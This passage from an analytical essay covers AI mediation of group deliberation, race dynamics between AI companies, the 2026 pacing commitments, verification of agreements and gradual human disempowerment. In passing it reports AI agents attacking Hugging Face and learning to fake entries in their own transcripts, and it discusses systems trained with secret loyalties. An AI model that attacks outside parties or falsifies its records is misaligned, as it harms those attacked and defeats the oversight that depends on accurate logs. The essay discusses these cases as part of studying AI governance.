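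Nobody has built such a machine, but researchers have tested whether current models can predict where a discussion will end. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, created an AI agent for each member of 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, starting each agent from that person's initial answer. In the main follow-up comparison, the agents reached full agreement 34 percentage points more often than the people did, and 44 points more often when they used a slower reasoning mode. The agents' agreement did not indicate whether their answer was right. A machine with this bias could report a consensus that people would never have reached, although the study tested a logic puzzle rather than a dispute about values.

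### An AI mediator

Machines might instead help people reach agreement themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the best-known experiment, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

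Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model then drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The program combined the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the drafts that did best. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The program then produced revised versions, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

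The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length.

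People also preferred the machine's revised statements to its first ones about two-thirds of the time. After the discussions, their positions had moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

The 56 per cent preference for the machine over the mediators is modest. The mediators were not professionals, and their groups had no chance to criticise their drafts. The participants also had no real decision to make. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine does not inform participants, so the position they agree on can be mistaken.

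Arrow's theorem also applies to the machine, because the machine combines rankings. Its voting method, like other ranked methods, breaks the fifth condition, so adding a third draft can change which of two others does better. But the machine also adds new options. The three groups in the example might all accept fast growth in medicine with strict limits on weapons, an option that was not on the original list.

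### Trials since 2024

Later work has been less encouraging about how much an AI improves a discussion. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of three divided money between charities, some with an AI facilitator and some without. Participants rated how satisfied they were, how far they felt heard, and how well their group had worked. On each measure, the average ratings with and without the facilitator differed by no more than 0.1 points.

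In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), members of 46 groups had to share what they knew to identify the best candidate. An AI that facilitated the whole group did best at bringing out that information. In half of the groups it facilitated, two or three members learned all of the best candidate's special strengths. The sample is small, and the kinds of messages people wrote did not clearly differ between these groups and those where the AI helped members individually. The task also had a correct answer, which a choice between futures may not have.

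People may also be unwilling to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if an AI facilitated it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The respondents did not see any of the AI's work, so they might change their minds after using it.

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the mediator's designers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) note that the original tests used groups of up to five and that statements for thousands of people might be too bland to mean anything. People could also misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. The mediator gave minority and majority views their proper weight at first, but gave minority views too much once it took criticisms into account.

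One proposal for larger groups is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the results in clusters of ten tables. People could inspect the statements at every level, but repeated combination can distort the outcome. If a simple majority decided at each level, a view could win with only 216 supporters, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A good mediator would do more than count majorities, but nobody has shown how well this method works.

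A machine can read a thousand opinions in seconds, but people still have to read and reply to what it writes. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that discuss issues on people's behalf. Shao's result is a reason for caution, because these representatives may agree when the people they represent would not. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI characters to teach people to find consensus themselves.

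### Whether the mediator steers

A mediator that chooses drafts to maximise agreement steers the group towards an aim that its designers set. The group may find several drafts acceptable, and the designers' rule for combining preferences determines which one is chosen. Suppose the three groups would rate two drafts as follows, with 7 the highest score.

| Draft | Builders | Gradualists | Sceptics | Total | Lowest score |
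|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4 |

A machine mediator that maximises total satisfaction will propose draft A, and one that protects the least satisfied group will propose draft B. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine. Someone who sees only the winning draft may not know there was a choice, which gives the mediator some of the power of a chair who sets the agenda.

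According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in *Science* in May 2025 that people may trust the mediator because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. A commentary in Communications of the ACM warns that people who think an AI is neutral may examine its drafts less critically. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's deeper objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In this view, people should be free to reason together without a system pushing them towards agreement.

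The designers reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise and reject. In their tests, they found no sign that bias in the statements explained how participants' views changed. Human mediators also steer groups, and outside judges thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own opinion. But a biased program could affect far more people than a biased human mediator, because every group in a country could use the same program.

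People can limit this power if they see several drafts, know which rule selected them, and can add drafts of their own. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the machine's prediction of how they will vote, so that they can correct it. These measures depend on people reading carefully, and people who approve an AI agent's actions often do not. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run the machine.

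### Control by a few

Even if a machine obeys people, it matters which people it obeys. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff decided whether to continue the tests, and Hugging Face had no say. "Human control" could come to mean control by the few companies and governments that own the most capable machines.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use capable machines to seize a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to try. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Machines that could do their work and were loyal only to the leader would remove that check.

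Two other dangers do not require open loyalty to a leader. Someone could train a system to serve them secretly while appearing to serve everyone, then install copies throughout a government. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to machines that surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

The argument assumes that machines will become good enough to replace most of the people a ruler needs, and that no rival with similar machines could stop the coup. Neither is certain, but the argument exposes a conflict with the premise about correction, because a machine that follows every instruction from its owner is easy to correct but also well suited to helping an owner seize power.

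Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, look for secret loyalties in their systems, and give several independent parties access to the best ones. They also recommend that governments buy the AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Sharing access makes it harder for one group to dominate but gives more people a chance to misuse dangerous abilities. A machine that refuses illegal orders would help only if people other than its owner could verify how it behaves.

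### Legitimate and imposed choices

Tessler and colleagues give an example of people successfully choosing an aim for an automated system. In the early 2000s, the United States allocated donated kidneys using a method based on how long patients had waited and how many years of life they were likely to gain. Critics said the method might be unfair to older people and gave too little weight to medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation with patients, doctors and others, a new formula included ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years.

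A few engineers could have written the same formula in an afternoon, but the public process was more legitimate because the people affected could have changed the result. This resembles the tracking condition for human control, applied to a whole population, since the formula would have been different if people's reasons had been different. A consultation that would produce the same answer whatever people said fails this test, even if everyone has a turn to speak.

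People also need information they can trust, and no single party should control which options they consider. These conditions can be met to different degrees, and an elected government may meet them better on some questions than others. A company that asks a thousand users what they want before making a decision does better than one that asks nobody, but the company still makes the decision.

Arrow's theorem means that the winners of a vote cannot always claim to have found what the people as a whole want, because another reasonable procedure might have given a different result. The losers need some other reason to accept the outcome, such as believing the process was fair or knowing they can try again later. The chance to reopen a decision also limits the power of whoever set the agenda. A choice that locks in the long-run course of civilisation would take that chance away, including from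 people not yet born, who had no part in the choice.

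## Whether competition lets anyone hold the chosen course

A country or company that has chosen an aim still has to pursue it among rivals with their own aims. The two captains racing through fog for the same berth can each steer perfectly and still collide. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes two versions of this problem, and a remedy for one may not solve the other.

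### Two kinds of race

Suppose two AI companies can each develop their next system cautiously or fast. The first number in each cell of the tables below rates the result for company A, and the second rates it for company B, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by going fast. A therefore gains 1 by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were cautious.

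| Assurance game | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each company would rather both were cautious than win a reckless race, perhaps because it thinks a system built in haste could harm its makers too. Each company now does better by being cautious if its rival is also cautious. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and speed is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so caution is better when p is above one half.

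In the assurance game, good evidence that the other company will be cautious may be enough to make each company cautious too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't change either company's best choice, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine of more than 1 for going fast. Repeating the game can also help. If a company that breaks the truce will face a fast rival in every later round, then with these payoffs it does at least as well by staying cautious when the chance of another round is at least one half. But companies that expect the race to end soon with a winner have no later rounds to worry about.

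Companies' statements about caution don't reliably show which game they are in. In both tables, a company does better if its rival is cautious, even if it plans to go fast itself, so it has a reason to recommend caution whatever it intends. The mathematician Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games like the second one.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats the choice between caution and speed as a matter of degree. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins.

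The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the losing teams get 1 − e, where e is their hostility to the winner. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so the one that takes the most risk is likely to win.

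In the simplest case to solve, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth an extra e whenever the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

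The teams have no reason to go lower once the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). (If this is 1 or more, they take every precaution.) With µ = 1 and two fully hostile teams, s is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. In this prisoner's dilemma, each team gets 0.25 on average, whereas both would have got 0.5 by taking every precaution.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

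| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk here, as one would expect. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks with safety. If all the teams know one another's strength, the strongest always wins, but it cuts its precautions until the runner-up has nothing to gain by undercutting it. It cuts them further when the runner-up is closer in strength.

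Whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 4, which makes skill matter more, the risk is 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent if all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. With µ = 10 and private knowledge, going from two fully hostile teams to five lowers it from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the winner among more teams is almost certainly strong enough not to gamble.

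Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, and the model allows only one race, with one winner. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other, and that teams that reach an agreement can escape this result. The teams in their model learn about each other's capability but cannot check whether a rival is keeping a promise about safety, which players of an assurance game need to know.

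### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI systems are developed. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The world lacked these tools, they said, and each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

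Comments by two of the signatories correspond to the two games. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, which is useful if companies would be cautious provided others were too. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an actual slowdown. His reasons were AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the July attack on Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their faults. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

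Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult.

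Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk also supported the idea, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). President Trump was sceptical.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asked why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, even a sincere one, which is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

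### What the companies gave up

The table separates what companies had actually given up by the end of November from what they had only promised.

| 2026 | Who | Gave up | Only promised | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Some privacy | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, for a time | Nothing further | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
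| 29 September | Six companies, in the White House accord | Nothing yet | Internal controls and outside auditors | Who signed |
| November | OpenAI | The secrecy of one measure of capability | Support for limits on how far AI surpasses people | The published figures, on OpenAI's word |
| 30 November | Anthropic | At least six weeks of training, and two weeks' use of each new model in capability research | A longer delay if the safety work is not ready | An earlier mention in a share prospectus |

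Embedded evaluators matter most for verification, because they could tell outsiders whether a company was keeping its other promises. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, since even a company with no misconduct has trade secrets to protect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. An agreement without penalties does not change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, although it may reassure companies that would be cautious anyway.

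Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the company's September pause had a "real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. Brockman has said that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. At the end of September, OpenAI stopped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By late November it was releasing new models again, and so was Google, thezvi reported.

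Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time. It also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

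Amodei argued that six weeks is a significant delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate METR published in November supports him. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks without progress would set the company back as much as twelve weeks would have a year earlier.

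METR's researchers also believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI, though the cause is harder to establish than the speed. If they are right, a company will lose more by waiting as the need to wait grows.

Critics doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start in January. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and listed this as a business risk. The critic accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The prospectus, backed by the law that protects shareholders, is therefore the best outside evidence that Anthropic kept a safety promise.

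Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers could keep buying improvements while the next model was delayed. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WSOC-TV reports. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches, so the rise does not necessarily mean that investors approved of the delay.

### A law, and something to measure

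Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, asks for legislation. He proposes five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and not only before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
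- Models above certain levels of capability could not be trained or used without matching safeguards.

A law of this kind could solve even a prisoner's dilemma, since it would penalise speed for everyone. Its opponents object for different reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening the public into supporting rules that would protect the company from competitors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports the opposite complaint, that slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

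Rules that depend on a model's capability need a way to measure it. OpenAI proposes perplexity, alongside other tests, and has published its own models' record despite the commercial sensitivity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the model's average penalty under the base-2 logarithmic score, the same rule used to reward the storm forecaster for honest forecasts. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has an average penalty of 3 and a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

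Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. The choice of tokens alone can change the figure. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/16. If one treats it as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although the two forecasts are equally good. An evaluator could correct for this by giving every model the same unseen text and measuring prediction error per letter instead of per token. Even then, perplexity would miss abilities a model gains from later training or better software around it.

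*Racing to the Precipice* also suggests a worry about published capability figures. Companies can use them to see how close their rivals are, and in the paper's model this knowledge can make the leader take more risks. Proof that safeguards are in place would not have that effect.

In the rest of their statement, Altman and Brockman propose that AI should not surpass people by more than an agreed amount, which could grow as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards work before passing each threshold. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The statement does not specify who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, but nobody can test that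 promise until keeping it means abandoning a successful project.

OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company in an assurance game would say this, but by Aumann's argument, so would a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down, so the pauses are better evidence than the statements.

### Whether slowing down loses the lead

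On a pessimistic reading, these pauses are about as much restraint as competition allows. They lasted weeks, but Amodei thinks a year or two would make the difference. He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

Amodei also argues, more hopefully, that companies can make caution an advantage by competing for people who value it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in it. The evidence is his own account. thezvi replies that a company which tries to lead in order to set an example also encourages others to race. A recruiting advantage may be enough to spread a safety practice that is easy to adopt, but it would have to be very large to make up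 for a year's delay.

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk challenged the assumption that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to figures it cites from the research group Epoch. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that the lead should be about 13 months, because American companies have about 16 times as much computing power. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

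ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They copy published methods and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would gain less from following them. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might leave the lead unchanged, since Chinese companies would have to wait for them too. However, that would not be pacing, because American companies would keep building more capable models in private.

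A rough calculation shows how much a limit on computing power might shorten the American lead. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to a 13-month lead, each adds about 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would then remove about half of today's lead, and cutting it to a quarter would remove nearly all of it. The loss might be smaller, because this calculation ignores the progress that Chinese companies would lose by having weaker American models to copy.

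There is little evidence for these figures, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and estimates of how much distillation helps vary widely. American companies are trying to prevent distillation, and Anthropic reports early evidence that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, which would make it easier for America to slow down without losing its lead. But China's progress would then depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China. Chinese companies also seem closest to American ones in writing software, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

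Even if ChinaTalk is right, its argument is a better case for a national law than for restraint by one company. Anthropic's nearest rivals are American, and a company that slows down alone can lose its lead to OpenAI or Google long before any Chinese company catches up. A law that slowed all of them would remove that danger and leave only the danger of Chinese companies catching up, which ChinaTalk thinks is smaller than people assume. The events of 2026 can't settle who is right about China, because no American pause lasted long enough to use up even a six-month lead.

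### The Montreal Protocol

Rival countries have at least once acted on a forecast and brought about the global outcome they chose. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would deplete the high-altitude ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs.

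Governments then adjusted the policy in response to new evidence, replacing the cut with a ban as the measurements got worse and substitutes improved. The ban took effect in rich countries in 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

The United States had an unusually strong incentive to make the cuts. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country made them, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that these figures explain much of the American enthusiasm for the treaty. The United States stood to gain whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.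 An AI company that slows down alone reduces the danger from its own systems but remains exposed to everyone else's.

The treaty also gave hesitant countries more reason to join. Members stopped trading in CFCs with non-members, so staying out cost more as more countries joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Similar pressure could be applied in AI, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and governments that controlled the supply could refuse to sell to those who broke an agreement. A few large producers also dominate the AI industry, as they did the CFC industry, which makes negotiation easier.

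Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and customers hardly noticed. A less capable AI model is a poor substitute for a more capable one, because customers pay for the same added capability that worries critics. Governments also shared the goal of an intact ozone layer, whereas people disagree about what they want from AI.

Verification was easier too, because CFCs mix into the air and anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and the next year they traced much of the rise to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't tell from their size or electricity use whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

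### Machines as inspectors

Machines might supply some of the verification that AI lacks. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that advanced chips should occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors could check whether the records from a sample of chips match the company's account of its training. If a secret training run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. The method needs a complete list of the chips, since a country could otherwise train on undeclared ones.

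An AI inspector might also overcome the companies' reluctance to reveal trade secrets. It could read a rival's code and training records, report only whether the rival had kept the agreed rules, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had read. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. If one company built it, it could secretly favor that company, and if both built it, it could still have a weakness that a clever model might exploit. OpenAI's agents learned in July to fake entries in their own transcripts, so an inspector could not rely on the records alone.

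The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how the believable commitments that Clarke and Whittlestone hope for could work in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program. Company A submits a program that is cautious if B's program is identical to it and fast otherwise. If B submits the same program, both companies are cautious and get 3 each. If B submits anything else, A's program goes fast, and B gets at most 2. Once both have submitted this program, neither can gain by switching to a different one, so the commitment holds without fines or later rounds.

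Real companies are harder to bind. A manager could override the program, and nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to know what it will do. People also could not correct a commitment that no manager could override, even if it proved to be a mistake. Inspection avoids this problem because people still make the decisions and learn only whether their rivals are keeping their word. That may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, companies that broke their word would still have to face a penalty, such as a refusal to sell them chips. If inspectors reported only on safeguards, they would also not reveal how close rivals were. In the model of the race, knowing this made the leader cut its precautions.

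## Whether people keep their influence as machines take over the work

People could lose their say over the future if the institutions that now serve them stopped needing them. This could happen even if rival companies kept their agreements and every machine did what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The term means a slow loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power.

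### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states often treat people badly, but they provide much of what people want. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People press for what they want by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate pressure. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people's work.

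For more than a century, about 60 per cent of economic output in the United States has gone to pay workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Firms pay wages because they need people's work, and they make what people want because people have those wages to spend.

Culture also depends on people. Beliefs and customs have always spread from person to person, so a belief or custom that ruined its followers would usually die out with them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave many rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

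Kulveit and colleagues argue that capable machines would remove the need for human work. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work, but AI could take over nearly all mental work, including any new jobs. Competition will push firms to let machines make decisions, and students will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Machines could also keep spreading an idea after it had ruined the people who believed it.

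Wages may give people little warning before they lose influence. In a simplified economic model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines do part of the work, then collapse before machines can do all of it. After that, people might still grow richer while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy. In a worse case, machines would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and some people could not afford necessities even while the economy boomed.

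People can lose influence even if every machine follows its instructions. One machine cuts a company's costs, another writes its advertisements, and a third drafts the regulations the company wants. Together, they leave people with less bargaining power. Making each machine easy to correct is therefore not enough to preserve people's influence.

### A state that no longer needs wages

Taxation shows how people could lose influence. Suppose a country has a yearly income of 100 units, 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and taxes both at 30 per cent. Later, when machines do most of the work, total income has tripled to 300 units, but wages have fallen to 15.

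| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 85.5 |
| Revenue lost if strikes halve wages | 30% | 2.5% |
| Revenue lost if owners move a fifth of profits abroad | 8% | 19% |

The figures are invented, and they understate the power of the earlier strike because it would also have cut profits. They show how a government that once had to worry about its workers would worry more about the owners of the machines.

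If the government paid households 60 units a year out of its new revenue, their after-tax income from wages and payments would rise from 42 to 70.5, but about 85 per cent of that income would depend on a payment the government could cut. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who rely on the state to fix an economic problem become more dependent on it just as it has less reason to serve them.

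Suppose a later government wants to spend half of the payment on data centres, which bring in more tax than people do. Neglecting people would no longer reduce its future revenue, as it would have in the old economy. Voters could still remove the government at the next election, but if machines had replaced the officials, judges, police and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse orders from a government that ignored the result. Everything up to the government ignoring the result could have happened without anyone intending harm.

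Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as evidence, because these states live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over much longer periods, found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, but it still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. No oil state has been able to do without nearly all of its people, so these cases cannot show what would happen in a state that could.

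### How the weakness spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence in the economy, the state or culture can be used to shape the other two for any purpose, so people may not be able to rely on a healthy state to restrain the economy, or on a healthy culture to restrain the state. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. In the tax example, the owners of the machines would pay 95 per cent of the government's revenue, and could also pay for campaigns and for the AI systems that voters ask about politics.

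Fixing one system can also weaken another. If people ask the state to protect them from machine-made propaganda, they give it power over what anyone may publish. Giving voters more direct power over the state leaves the state more exposed to whatever is shaping voters' opinions.

But the tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 per cent did by the early 2020s, after doctors, campaigners and courts had turned against the industry. So a harmful influence that spreads from the economy to politics and culture can also provoke opposition.

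### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's central criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and none that slows it, so the society they describe slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, they treat technology as a force that develops by its own logic while society adapts. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may decide not to go through.

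People also respond to what they believe is coming, as depositors do when they start a run on a bank. Jedlička therefore expects that fear of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists. He calls this sudden break a social singularity and thinks it could redirect or reverse a gradual trend.

His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and unite against it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken any resistance. But they propose remedies, which would make little sense if they thought opposition was hopeless. They don't explain who would resist, or under what conditions resistance would succeed. The employees who called for tools to slow AI down in July 2026 are a small example of the reaction that Jedlička expects.

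Conflict can change the course of events without giving people more control. English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s lost after facing soldiers and the death penalty. Later unions won shorter hours and safer factories, largely because employers could not run the factories without workers. Much of the power to resist has therefore come from employers' need for workers, which machines would remove, so resistance is more likely to succeed while people still do the work.

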